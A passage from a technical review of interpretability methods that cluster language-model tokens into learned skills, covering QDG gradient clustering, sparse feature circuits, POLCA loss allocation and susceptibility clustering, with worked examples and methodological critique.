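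Choosing well-predicted tokens also limits which units QDG can find. Near-zero losses are the most common in Pythia, but they add little to the average loss. Most of the average comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, to which the model gives probabilities between about 3% and 0.1%. Some units narrow down the possible next tokens without identifying the correct one. In the "Marta" example, the grammatical rule alone gives the correct token a probability of only 1 in 100. QDG could include a token predicted with this rule only if other units raised its probability much further.

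### Do the cluster sizes fit the theory?

If each cluster were one quantum and the sample were representative, cluster sizes would follow the power law that the quantization model assumes for the quanta. A plot of cluster size against rank, from largest to smallest, would be a straight line with slope −(1+α) on logarithmic axes.

For Pythia, the predicted slope of −1.08 means that cluster size should fall by a factor of 12 when rank increases by a factor of 10. Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of −1.24, which corresponds to a fall by a factor of 17.

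The number of clusters affects this measurement. If the algorithm divides 10,000 tokens into 200 clusters, it may merge many small groups, and the curve ends at rank 200. If it makes 1,000 clusters, it may split large groups. The researchers didn't know the right number, so they drew curves for many choices and found the *envelope*, a line along the outer edge of all the curves. They then measured its slope between ranks 100 and 1,000.

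They tested this approach on artificial gradients from 1,000 groups whose sizes followed a known power law. Each gradient was its group's random central vector plus noise. The curves looked most like Pythia's when the vectors had 1,000 dimensions and the noise was twice as large as the typical differences between the centers. At that noise level, two gradients from the same group have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2, compared with about 0 for gradients from different groups. Each curve's slope depended on the number of clusters and the range of ranks. The envelope's slope was more stable but still off by about 0.2.

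An error of 0.2 is large for this purpose, because the measurement is then consistent with slopes from −1.04 to −1.44, and therefore with α from 0.04 to 0.44.

A test on the parity task was less encouraging. The researchers trained a network with 500 hidden neurons and applied QDG to 10,000 inputs that it answered almost perfectly. Inputs from the same subtask had more similar gradients on average than inputs from different subtasks, so the gradients contained information about the true units. But the measured slope was about −1.1, while the true slope was −1.4. If QDG had the same bias on Pythia, the true slope would be around −1.5, much further from the prediction. There is no strong reason to assume the same bias in such a different network, but the error was larger than 0.2 even on data where each input depended on one known subtask.

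The small sample adds to the uncertainty. With α at 0.083, the hundredth quantum should account for about 5 of every 10,000 tokens in ordinary text, and the thousandth for less than one. Selecting tokens that the model predicts well should raise these numbers, because it leaves out quanta the model hasn't learned. Even so, much of the slope probably comes from clusters with only a few tokens.

Word frequencies could be a simpler explanation for the power law in cluster sizes. In ordinary text, they follow a power law with a slope near −1, known as Zipf's law. Since most QDG clusters contain a single answer, sorting the same 10,000 tokens by answer alone might produce a similar slope. Michaud and colleagues don't report this comparison, so the measured slope is weak evidence that the clusters are quanta.

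### Attaching a circuit to each cluster

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) reused the technique in *Sparse Feature Circuits* to find behaviors worth explaining in Pythia-70M. They then looked for a *circuit* behind each cluster, a set of connected parts inside the model that produces the prediction.

Marks and colleagues built their circuits from features found by *sparse autoencoders*, which work like crosscoders but break down the activity of one trained model instead of several checkpoints. For each cluster, they estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the loss. They kept the features with large effects and used a similar calculation to find the important connections between them.

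They also tried clustering on inputs other than loss gradients, including the model's internal activity, the activity of the sparse features, and the estimated effect of each feature on the prediction. For these inputs, they applied spectral clustering to 8,192 tokens and chose the total number of clusters that maximized how many contained more than one example.

They clustered the loss gradients from 100,000 tokens. Spectral clustering was impractical because it would have had to compare about 5 billion pairs of gradients, so they used k-means. They first compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers with a random projection, which replaces the original entries with random combinations of them and roughly preserves the distances between vectors.

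The circuits showed that a coherent cluster can combine several mechanisms. In one cluster, the model continues numbered sequences. Some features in its circuit increase many numbers and letters by one. Others respond to a specific repeated pattern, such as "A3" followed later by another "A", and retrieve the 3 so that the model can predict 4.

In another cluster, the word to predict is always "to" before a verb. The model predicts it with two partly separate mechanisms. One handles phrases such as "They were excited to", where "to" directly follows a word that can introduce it. The other handles phrases such as "They asked us to", where an object comes between that word and "to". The clustering algorithm grouped these examples together, as a reader probably would. A cluster can therefore contain more than one unit, but it is still a reasonable place to start looking for one.

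The strongest evidence for the circuits comes from a different task, subject-verb agreement. Marks and colleagues replaced everything outside a circuit with its average activity. Fewer than 100 features and error terms (activity the autoencoders fail to capture) preserved most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 individual neurons to preserve half. But the researchers chose the agreement examples themselves, and they call evaluating the automatically discovered clusters and their circuits an important open problem.

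### Would the algorithm find groups anyway?

Spectral clustering returns as many groups as the researcher requests, even if the data have no natural divisions. Suppose six gradients point at 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75°. When set to two groups, the algorithm separates the first three from the last three. It puts the gradients at 30° and 45° in different groups, although they are as similar as any other adjacent pair.

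The parity experiment is the best existing control because the researchers knew the correct groups. It shows that gradients can reflect real units in a small network, but it doesn't show that the units of a language model are equally separate. Circuits are a further check because they can reveal different mechanisms within a cluster. This check is less independent when the clustering and the circuit use the same sparse features.

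Gordon and colleagues base their clusters on susceptibilities, which would be formally related to loss gradients if the loss landscape were not degenerate. They list all their clusters, compare them with random sets of tokens, and check whether the groups persist in larger models. Michaud and colleagues report no equivalent checks for QDG on Pythia.

One missing control is to run QDG on an untrained model with the same architecture. That model would have learned nothing, so any clusters would come from the text, the architecture or the shared answers. Another is to repeat the analysis with different samples of tokens and with models trained from different seeds. If the boundaries between clusters moved each time, the clusters would be poor candidates for real units.

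Researchers could also test a cluster by using half of its tokens to identify the weights or features that matter, disabling these, and measuring the loss on the other half. If the cluster represented a single unit, the loss should rise on nearly all the remaining tokens, but rise much less on tokens outside the cluster that have the same answer. Comparing tokens with the same answer is essential because disabling whatever makes the model produce a comma would raise the loss on every cluster of commas.

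## How does splitting the loss by direction in weight space uncover hidden transitions?

QDG examines a single trained model and puts each token in only one group. Kangaslahti and colleagues instead follow each token through training with Projection-Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA). They divide every change in the token's loss among directions in weight space and look for tokens whose loss fell at the same time along the same direction. A token that depends on several units can belong to a different group along each direction. If a group's loss drops along one direction after the ordinary loss curve has flattened, they call the drop a *hidden breakthrough*.

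### Dividing a change in loss among the weights

POLCA extends an older method, Loss Change Allocation (LCA). When training moves the weights from θ_t to θ_(t+1), the loss changes by approximately

Σ (gradient entry of weight *i*) × (movement of weight *i*).

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, treat each term as the contribution of one weight. A negative term means the weight helped lower the loss. The terms add up to the total change in loss, apart from an error that arises because the gradient changes during the step. To reduce this error, they average the gradients at the start, middle and end of the step, counting the middle one four times as much as each of the others.

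In their small image classifiers, only 50% to 58% of the weights that had any effect were helping at a typical step, and most weights switched between helping and hurting. A single weight's record is therefore too noisy to show clearly how a skill developed.

### From weights to directions

Kangaslahti and colleagues replace the individual weights with a *basis*, a set of perpendicular directions that can each involve every weight. For a token *x* and a basis vector *b* of length 1, the contribution is

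⟨b, ∇L(x; θ_t)⟩ · ⟨b, θ_(t+1) − θ_t⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for a dot product. The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along *b*, and the second is how far the weights moved along *b*.

Suppose a model has two weights, a token's gradient is (−3, −1), and both weights rise by 0.1. LCA splits the change in the token's loss between the weights, with −0.3 for the first and −0.1 for the second. If the basis vectors instead point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), the total is still −0.4, but all of it belongs to (1, 1) because the weights didn't move along (1, −1).

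The researchers build their basis from directions in which the loss curves steeply:

1. At a checkpoint, take the Hessian of the average loss on a sample of training data.
2. Remove the part that lies along directions already in the basis.
3. Add the top eigenvector of what remains.
4. Repeat at the next checkpoint.

For a model with 9 million weights, the Hessian has about 90 trillion entries. The researchers calculate only its products with particular vectors, which is enough to find the top eigenvectors without writing out the whole matrix.

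The first-order formula is unreliable when curvature is high, so the method adds the term ½·λ(x, b)·⟨b, θ_(t+1) − θ_t⟩², where λ(x, b) is the curvature of the token's loss along *b*. In the two-weight example, the movement along (1, 1) has length 0.14. If the curvature is 8, the correction is +0.08, which brings the contribution to −0.32.

Measuring the curvature separately for every token would take too much computation. The researchers instead estimate each token's curvature by scaling the curvature of the average loss by how much the token's gradient along *b* changed between checkpoints, relative to the change in the average gradient. If their approximations hold, the corrected contribution is the movement along *b* times the average of the token's gradients along *b* at the two checkpoints.

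They tested the estimate on 400 tokens and found a typical error of 0.145, but they don't give the size of the true values for comparison. They also say the correction changes the curves very little. The table they cite lists a cosine similarity of 0.0005 and a distance of 0.99987, which support this only if the two values were swapped.

### Two drops inside one smooth curve

A token's *projected loss* along *b* is the sum of its contributions along *b* since the start of training, so it starts at zero. The invented token below has two S-shaped projected losses. Each falls by about 2, one centered at step 4,000 and the other at step 6,000.

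| Step | Projected loss along b₁ | Projected loss along b₂ | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.50 |
| 2,000 | −0.20 | −0.03 | 4.27 |
| 4,000 | −0.96 | −0.23 | 3.31 |
| 5,000 | −1.43 | −0.53 | 2.54 |
| 6,000 | −1.73 | −1.00 | 1.77 |
| 8,000 | −1.93 | −1.76 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | −1.96 | −1.96 | 0.58 |

The exact loss (the ordinary token loss) falls in one broad drop. It falls fastest at step 5,000, when neither part is at its steepest, so the two separate drops are visible only in the projected losses.

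The projected losses add up to the change in exact loss only if the basis covers all the movement of the weights. A basis of a few dozen directions out of millions misses some of the change. A projected loss can also fall by more than the exact loss if movement in other directions raises the loss.

### Grouping and dating the curves

For each direction, an algorithm called HDBSCAN clusters the projected loss curves. It links curves that lie close together, removes the weakest links step by step, and keeps the groups that stay connected over a wide range of cut-offs. It treats the remaining curves as outliers. Unlike the spectral clustering in QDG, HDBSCAN doesn't require choosing the number of groups beforehand, but it does require a minimum group size.

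The researchers date a breakthrough with a formula from Chen and colleagues. For a curve f and an interval Δ, they look for the time t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

This is the point of greatest upward acceleration. It marks the start of a jump on a rising score, such as accuracy, but on a falling loss it marks where the fall levels off. In the example above, the drops begin in earnest around steps 2,700 and 4,700, but the formula would give about 5,300 and 7,300. Kangaslahti and colleagues describe the result as the start of the breakthrough, so they may have reversed the sign when applying the formula. If they didn't, a drop that began before the exact loss flattened could still count as hidden because it ended afterwards.

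### Can the method find the skill of carrying?

The researchers first tested the method on a task with known skills, training a three-layer transformer with about 9 million parameters to add two three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 tokens, the four output digits of each of 1,250 sums. For each token, the model must work out the digit in a particular place, and for some it must also carry a 1. In 907 + 526 = 1,433, for example, the model must carry into the tens place and the thousands place.

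The researchers added a basis vector every 200 steps of the 10,000-step run, for a total of 50. They discarded directions along which the average projected loss rose, since these probably reflect oscillation. Along each remaining direction, they also discarded tokens whose own projected loss rose.

Clustering the exact loss curves largely recovered the digit's place, because the four places have very different loss curves, but it did not recover carrying. The table compares the purest carry cluster from each method. "Purity" is the share of tokens in the cluster that involve a carry. "Recall" is the share of all carry tokens, excluding those HDBSCAN marked as outliers, that the cluster contains.

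| Curves clustered | Purity | Recall | Share of clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact loss | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0 |
| LCA on 50 single weights | 0.792 | 0.772 | 0.019 |
| Squared gradient along POLCA's directions | 0.664 | 0.947 | 0.284 |
| POLCA without the curvature correction | 0.948 | 0.767 | 0.307 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.736 | 0.355 |
| POLCA with checkpoints in shuffled order | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.304 |
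| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 0.655 | 0.031 |

The researchers counted only clusters whose carries were mostly into the tens or hundreds place, because a carry into the thousands place just means the first digit is 1. If the input digits are random, about 47% of tens and hundreds digits involve a carry. The exact-loss score of 0.514 is therefore hardly better than no separation, while a score of 0.973 is close to perfect.

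### How much of the carrying result comes from POLCA?

The comparison with exact loss is biased toward POLCA, because each score is the maximum over all clusters. Exact loss gives one curve per token and produced two clusters. POLCA gives up to 50 curves per token, and the researchers cluster the tokens again for each direction. With more clusters to choose from, POLCA would tend to get a higher maximum even if the directions were meaningless.

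The other methods with up to 50 attempts are a fairer comparison. POLCA also did better than single weights, which suggests that carrying involves combinations of weights. But random directions reached 0.902 and beat the same Hessian procedure with the checkpoints in shuffled order. Each basis has only one set of reported results, with no repeated runs, so luck could explain part of the 0.07 gap between POLCA and random directions. The carrying result is good evidence for splitting the loss by direction but only weak evidence for choosing the directions from the Hessian.

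The researchers also tuned POLCA on the arithmetic task, choosing the clustering settings that maximized performance and the Hessian basis because it did better than several alternatives. The score of 0.973 may therefore overstate how well POLCA would recover a skill that nobody had labeled.

Discarding tokens could also help separate the carries. On average, the filter removed 2,360.8 of the 5,000 tokens along each direction. If 470 of 1,000 tokens involve a carry, and movement along a direction helps most of those but hurts most of the others, the filter might keep 400 carry tokens and 100 others. The share of carries would then rise from 47% to 80% before any clustering. This would be real information about the direction, but it would come from the sign of the total change in loss, not the timing of a breakthrough. Kangaslahti and colleagues don't report the share of carries among the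 tokens that passed the filter, so it's unclear how much the clustering added.

The paper interprets the discarded tokens as evidence that any given direction is irrelevant to learning many examples. But a rising projected loss means that movement along the direction made those predictions worse, not that it had no effect. The filter also removed close to half the tokens, about as many as it would if the sign of each token's change were random.

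### Are the late drops real?

The choice of directions matters much more for hidden breakthroughs. The arithmetic model's exact loss flattens at around step 1,000, and a cluster has a hidden breakthrough if its tokens break through, on average, after that step. 35.5% of POLCA's clusters have one, compared with 3.1% of clusters from random directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues conclude that a random basis isn't enough to find late breakthroughs.

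The figure of zero for exact loss is less informative because, with two clusters, the share could only be zero, a half or one. The researchers also set the threshold where the exact loss flattens.

The formula assigns a date to any curve, so even pure noise would get a random date, probably after step 1,000, because nine-tenths of the run comes after that point. The low score for random directions suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation. But oscillation could still matter, because the Hessian procedure selects the directions most likely to oscillate, and a direction can oscillate while its average loss falls.

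The squared gradient result is another reason for caution. The squared gradient measures how sensitive a token's loss is to movement along a direction, regardless of whether the weights moved or the prediction improved. Yet 28.4% of its clusters passed the test for a hidden breakthrough, not far below POLCA's share. The researchers attribute most of POLCA's advantage on this measure to its basis. The count therefore shows that something changes late along these directions, but not necessarily that the model gains an ability.

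### Breakthroughs in English text

In *Loss in the Crowd*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2024) tested an early version of POLCA on arithmetic alone. The later study adds a three-layer transformer with 40 million parameters, trained on about 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia. The researchers followed 12,600 test tokens and built a basis of 30 vectors, keeping 26. They discarded an average of 6,655.5 tokens, or 53%, along each direction.

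Nobody has a list of the skills in ordinary text, so they labeled the clusters by part of speech. For each token and the three tokens before it, they found the smallest set of parts of speech that covered 70% of the cluster. A cluster had a simple label if that set contained no more than two parts of speech. They then refined the labels by reading the ten examples closest to the cluster's most central curve. Of the 26 directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label.

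Along direction 13, one cluster contains "from" and "the" after the first clause of a sentence, and another contains commas that close a parenthetical phrase. Direction 10 has a cluster for "of" and another for punctuation after a noun phrase. Direction 16 has a cluster for starting or continuing foreign names. Direction 23 separates noun phrases that rename the noun before them from similar phrases that don't, and the loss rises for one group as it falls for the other. Clustering the exact loss found only padding (filler added to short texts) and continuations of multi-token nouns.

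These groups are broader than most of the QDG clusters, partly because each HDBSCAN cluster had to contain at least 300 tokens, which is 2.4% of the sample. If the quantization model is right and α is 0.083, only the three most common quanta each account for that large a share of ordinary text. Rare skills would be outliers or part of a larger group.

The share of 22 out of 26 is hard to interpret because the researchers don't report how many random groups of tokens would also get a simple label. Some might, since common nouns and proper nouns make up much of an encyclopedia. A direction also counts as a success even if only one of its clusters has such a label. But the labels cover only skills that parts of speech can describe, so some unlabeled clusters may be meaningful too.

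The clusters also don't correspond one to one with units. Repeated line breaks form a cluster along each of directions 13, 16 and 23. Either the model learned several things about line breaks, or the basis split one skill into three. In the arithmetic model, the three purest carry clusters also came from different directions. Conversely, Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that one eigenvector may combine many concepts. They suggest that non-perpendicular directions might separate concepts more cleanly, although the contributions would then no longer add up properly.

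### Are the steepest directions where learning happens?

The original reason for a Hessian basis was that gradients seemed to lie mostly in the subspace spanned by a few top eigenvectors. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) found this in classifiers, where the number of such eigenvectors matched the number of classes. The subspace stayed roughly the same over hundreds of training steps, and they inferred that learning may happen mostly within it.

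Later experiments contradict that inference. Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, restricted each training update to the top eigenvectors, and the training loss stopped falling. They saw similar behavior with several training methods, including adaptive optimizers, the type used for the POLCA models. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that when the researchers removed the top directions from each update to small image classifiers, the loss fell just as it did in ordinary training.

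Overshooting explains how the gradient can point along a direction in which the model makes no progress. If the slope along a direction is g and the curvature is λ, a step of size η changes the loss by

−ηg² + ½·λ·η²g².

With a gradient of g = 1 and a learning rate of η = 0.1, the loss falls by 0.095 if the curvature is 1 but rises by 0.025 if it is 25. At the higher curvature, the weights bounce from one side of a steep valley to the other. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why steps along the steepest directions can raise the loss while steps along the other directions lower it.

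Kangaslahti and colleagues knew of this problem. They expected the very top eigenvectors to reflect oscillation, so they collected directions from many checkpoints and discarded those that raised the average loss. This makes their basis more defensible than the top eigenvectors from a single checkpoint. But they don't report how much of the total fall in loss lies along the directions they kept. In the English plots, the projected losses typically change by 0.1 to 1 nat, while the exact loss starts at around 10. The hidden breakthroughs may therefore be a small part of what the model learned.

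### A sharp drop without a sudden gain

Even a real drop in loss along one direction doesn't have to mean a sudden gain in ability. Suppose a model with two weights moves straight downhill at constant speed, and its loss falls by 1 every 1,000 steps. Its path curves, pointing along b₁ at the start, along b₂ after 5,000 steps, and in the opposite direction to b₁ after 10,000. At each step, b₂'s share of the fall in loss is the squared sine of the angle between the path and b₁.

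| Step | Angle from b₁ | Fall along b₁ per 1,000 steps | Fall along b₂ per 1,000 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2,500 | 45° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 90° | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 7,500 | 135° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 180° | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The projected loss along b₂ follows an S-shaped curve with a clear midpoint, even though the model improved at the same rate throughout. The curve reflects a turn in the model's path through weight space, which may well mean that the model has begun to learn something different, especially if the tokens whose predictions improve have something in common. But the S-shape alone doesn't show whether the model learned a skill suddenly or learned it steadily while its weights changed direction.

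As with the QDG clusters, an intervention would be a stronger test. Researchers could take a checkpoint from after a hidden breakthrough, undo only the movement along the relevant direction, and check whether the loss rises mainly on the cluster's tokens. Kangaslahti and colleagues report no such intervention.

Some evidence for hidden transitions doesn't depend on a choice of directions. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) examines how models learn to match verbs with their subjects in sentences such as "The key to the cabinets is here", where a noun closer to the verb could mislead the model. The study uses PolyPythia, a set of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters trained from several random seeds. Splitting the test sentences into subsets revealed a sequence of breakthroughs, roughly in order of how far back the model had to look. This supports the idea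 that one grammatical skill can consist of several parts learned at different times. However, the study uses hand-defined subsets and measures accuracy, a metric that can make steady progress look abrupt.

### What it would take to use larger models

POLCA needs checkpoints close enough together to follow the loss, and it needs the Hessian's top eigenvectors, which take a lot of compute to find for a large model. Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest using a basis that takes less compute, because random directions did nearly as well at finding carries. Such a basis would help with grouping tokens, but random directions missed most of the hidden breakthroughs.

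The spacing of checkpoints is at least as serious a limit. The researchers measured the English model every 200 steps. They describe measuring the arithmetic model every 20 steps, but their table of settings lists an interval of 5. Their formula assumes that the gradient changes at a steady rate between checkpoints, which is less plausible over longer intervals. For most of a Pythia run, the public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so testing the method on those models would probably require retraining them and saving far more checkpoints.

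## How do susceptibilities group tokens by the way the model predicts them?

Unlike POLCA, susceptibilities need only one checkpoint and no Hessian. The method randomly varies the weights of one part of the model and records which predictions get worse when the model as a whole gets worse. Gordon and colleagues applied it to 780,000 tokens in context with Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model, and found 510 clusters.

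### What a susceptibility measures

In physics, a susceptibility is the rate at which a material responds to a small outside influence, such as a magnetic field. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models, with a small change in the data as the outside influence. Making one token in context slightly more common would shift the local posterior, the distribution over nearby weights that favors low loss. The susceptibility measures how that shift would affect one component of the model, such as an attention head.

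An *observable*, φ_C(w), measures the effect on a component C. It is the rise in average loss when C's weights change and all other weights keep their trained values. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ_C over the local posterior changes with h, divided by nβ. The factor nβ sets how strongly the posterior favors low loss.

Nobody has to change the data to calculate it. Raising h makes a setting of the weights less likely if the token's loss there, ℓ(w), is high compared with the average loss, L(w). The rate of change therefore reduces to a covariance over the original local posterior:

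χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)].

A covariance is positive if two quantities tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The table below gives a made-up example with four sampled settings of a head that copies names and three possible continuations of "Paul thanked".

| Rise in average loss | "Marta", loss relative to average | "her" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
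| 0.01 | −2.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.02 | −2.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.03 | −2.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.04 | −2.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The susceptibility is −0.0025 for "Marta", +0.0025 for "her" and 0 for "the". Changes that damage the head make "Marta" less likely and "her" more likely, which suggests that the head normally supports the first prediction and works against the second. Baker and colleagues call these two cases expression and suppression. They apply the terms after subtracting each component's average over all tokens, so the signs are relative to that average.

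In a 3-million-parameter model, Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between susceptibilities and the change in a token's loss when they removed a head. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information. But it also means the two measures differ on which heads matter for which tokens. Removing a head is the more direct test of dependence, so a large susceptibility doesn't prove that the model uses the head to predict the token.

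### Sampling the weights

Researchers estimate the covariance with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), the same kind of sampling that Hoogland and colleagues used to estimate the local learning coefficient. *Patterning* (2026) describes SGLD as gradient descent with added Gaussian noise. Each step also pulls the weights back toward their trained values.

For Pythia-14M, Gordon and colleagues ran four such chains and took 100 samples from each, 55 steps apart. Samples from the same chain resemble one another, so the 400 samples contain less information than 400 independent samples would. Baker and colleagues call sampling quality their main limitation and say that the effect of the sampling settings is poorly understood.

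The distance the samples travel is one of those unknowns. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examined it in Pythia-1B. With standard settings, sampling moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. With a pull strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only that pull and the noise, and contained no information about the loss. Anyone using this sampler should therefore check that the sampled models still make the original model's predictions. The result doesn't show that the Pythia-14M susceptibilities are wrong, because Ji and colleagues were studying the learning coefficient in a much larger model.

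Repeating the estimate for each component gives every token in context a vector, with 32 entries for Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues describe the components as attention heads, but this model has only 24 heads. In each of the six models they studied, the number of components equals the number of heads plus layers plus two. The vectors therefore probably also include an entry for each MLP layer, one for the embedding table and one for the output table.

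The method takes a lot of computation for such small models because each component needs its own samples. The runs used 16 GPUs for Pythia-14M and 40 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, and took up to five days.

### Patterns in the text and responses to them

Gordon and colleagues first use the text alone to explain why tokens with similar vectors should belong together. The text's statistics can be put in a table with a column for every possible context and a row for every possible next token. Each entry is the probability of that token after that context. A *singular value decomposition* expresses the table as a sum of simpler tables, which Chen and Murfet call *modes*. Each mode links a pattern over contexts to a pattern over continuations, and a number called its singular value gives its strength.

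The worked example has three equally common contexts, all ending in a full stop. A capitalized word always follows the first, a newline always follows the second, and each follows the third half the time. The decomposition then has two modes, and every probability in the table is the sum of their contributions.

| Next token | First context | Second context | Third context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalized word | 1 = ½ + ½ | 0 = ½ − ½ | ½ = ½ + 0 |
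| Newline | 0 = ½ − ½ | 1 = ½ + ½ | ½ = ½ + 0 |

The average mode contributes ½ everywhere. The contrast mode adds ½ when the continuation fits the context and subtracts ½ when it doesn't. It contributes nothing in the third context, where both continuations are equally likely. When the table is weighted by how common each context is, the singular values are 0.71 for the average mode and 0.58 for the contrast mode.

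Modes don't always match the distinctions a reader would draw. If a capitalized word followed the third context 90% of the time, that context would still not contribute to the second mode. The first mode would combine capitalized words and newlines in a 9:1 ratio, exactly the ratio in which they follow the third context.

A token in context has a *propensity* for each pairing of a context pattern α with a continuation pattern β. It is the strength of α in the context multiplied by the strength of β in the token. If s_αβ is the propensity and χ_αβ is the vector of the components' responses to the pairing, the token's susceptibility vector is

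χ = Σ s_αβ·χ_αβ − χ̄,

where χ̄ is the same for every token. The propensities depend only on the text, and the responses depend on the model as well.

If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, they have similar propensities, so their vectors must also be similar. Two tokens can also have similar vectors because the model has not learned the pattern that distinguishes them. Gordon and colleagues expect a cluster to form where many tokens share a strong propensity for a mode and the model responds strongly to that mode.

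They emphasize pairings in which the context and continuation patterns come from the same mode, but those pairings are not enough even in their own example. The table shows the sign of each propensity.

| Token in context | Both average | Both contrast | Average context, contrast continuation | Contrast context, average continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalized word after first context | + | + | + | + |
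| Newline after second context | + | + | − | − |
| Capitalized word after third context | + | 0 | + | 0 |
| Newline after third context | + | 0 | − | 0 |

The first two rows match in both same-mode columns and in their sizes. Yet Pythia-14M has several clusters of capitalized words after a full stop and a separate cluster of newlines after a full stop. Under the theory, the mixed pairings must separate these clusters, so assigning one cluster to each mode is too simple.

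Finding clusters also can't test the equation, because the equation is true of any model, including an untrained one. No one can calculate the modes of real text either, because that would require knowing the true probability of every token after every context. Gordon and colleagues therefore present the link between clusters and modes as a hypothesis.

### From vectors to clusters

The 780,000 tokens came from 13 parts of the Pile, 60,000 from each, including code, court opinions, emails from the energy company Enron and automatically generated mathematics problems. This equal split gives specialized text much more influence than it would have in a random sample of the Pile. Unlike Michaud and colleagues, the researchers did not limit the sample to tokens that the model predicts well.

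They first standardized each component's values to have a mean of zero and the same spread, so that no component would dominate. They then subtracted each token's average across components, which removes the response that all the components share. For example, vectors of (5, 4, 3) and (2, 1, 0) both become (1, 0, −1). In Pythia-14M, the strongest common pattern explains 71% of the variation, so the clusters depend on the much smaller differences between components.

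Next, they built a graph linking each token to its 45 nearest neighbors. Each link has weight exp(−d²/(σ₁σ₂)), where d is the distance between the two tokens and σ₁ and σ₂ are their distances to their own 45th nearest neighbors. Dividing by σ₁σ₂ adjusts for how crowded the region around each token is.

A good cluster in this graph has low *conductance*:

Cond(S) = (weight of links leaving S) / min(vol(S), vol(rest)).

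The volume, vol, is the sum of the link weights at every token in the set, so links inside the set count twice. If the links inside a cluster weigh 900 in total and those leaving it weigh 200, its volume is 2,000 and its conductance is 0.1. A small random set of tokens has a conductance near 1, because almost all of its links lead outside the set.

To search for such sets, the algorithm picks a random token and ranks the others by *personalized PageRank*. This score is the share of time a random walk along the links spends at each token, given a 0.1% chance of returning to the starting token at every step. The algorithm adds tokens one at a time in ranked order, then keeps the resulting set with the lowest conductance.

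Most tokens lie in a large, dense region with no clear boundaries, at least near the start of the search. If the best set contains more than 99% of the ranked tokens, the algorithm treats the set as part of this region and excludes all of them as later starting points. It also rejects sets of fewer than 20 tokens. The search then continues from the remaining tokens until fewer than 0.1% are left.

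Unlike QDG, this procedure doesn't require choosing the number of clusters in advance, and it can leave some tokens unclustered. But each ranking covers only about 10,000 tokens, so a cluster can't contain much more than 1% of the sample. A very common unit would have to be split into several clusters or go undetected in the dense region.

### What the 510 clusters contain

The clusters contain 976 tokens on average and cover about 64% of the sample if none overlap. Gordon and colleagues say that no token belongs to more than one cluster, but their published algorithm only prevents clustered tokens from starting new clusters, so those tokens could still be added to other clusters. The share of tokens covered could therefore be lower, and at least a third are in no cluster.

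Many clusters separate different uses of the same token. Asterisks that mean multiplication are in different clusters from those that mark italics in plain text. Opening parentheses after a function name, as in f(x), are in different clusters from those that introduce a multiple-choice option. Opening and closing quotation marks are also in different clusters.

Other clusters contain several different tokens. One contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, and another contains letters used as variable names after a multiplication sign. Others contain months and seasons, or words such as "However" and "Therefore" at the start of a sentence. A typical cluster is less varied than these examples. The average entropy of the tokens in a cluster is 1.23, equivalent to two or three equally common tokens.

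The 510 clusters don't amount to 510 units of capability, even if each one reflects something the model has learned. Two clusters contain "States" after "United", and at least four contain the conjunction "and", mostly in lists. The researchers couldn't clearly describe one of the clusters. Many of the mathematics clusters come from one dataset with rigid wording, such as "Let" followed by a variable name.

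Some clusters are linked because they cover successive parts of the same structure. In HTML, the code behind web pages, a tag such as "div" must be opened and later closed. Separate clusters cover the opening bracket, the tag's name, its attributes, the closing bracket and the name in the closing tag. The model needs the name in the opening tag to predict the name in the closing tag. Mathematics problems follow a similar sequence, from "Let" or "Suppose" to "Calculate" or "What is" and then to an answer such as "True". These links plausibly explain how units could depend on one another, but Gordon and colleagues inferred them from examples. They did not disrupt one cluster's prediction mechanism to see if the next cluster's failed.

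### How reliable are the labels?

The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the cluster labels, and the researchers reviewed them. They also tested 12 clusters by checking whether 30 tokens from each fit a common theme. In seven clusters, more than 90% of the tokens fit, and only one cluster was below 75%.

Those scores leave out uncertain cases. In the cluster for months and seasons, 24 tokens fit, two did not and four were uncertain, which gives 92%. Counting the uncertain cases as failures would give 80%. The researchers also picked some of the 12 clusters for their variety or to illustrate a type, rather than at random.

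A cluster that contains only one token can also get a high score easily. One of the 12 is labeled as the word "will" in diverse contexts, and any random set of occurrences of "will" would fit that label perfectly. A better control would compare each cluster with random examples of the same token. If readers could tell the two apart from the context, the cluster would reflect more than the token's identity.

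### Do the clusters come from the model or the text?

Gordon and colleagues tested whether the shape of the loss landscape matters by replacing the local posterior with plain Gaussian noise around the trained weights, so the samples were no longer weighted toward low loss.

| Measure | Local posterior | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Average cluster size | 976 | 567 |
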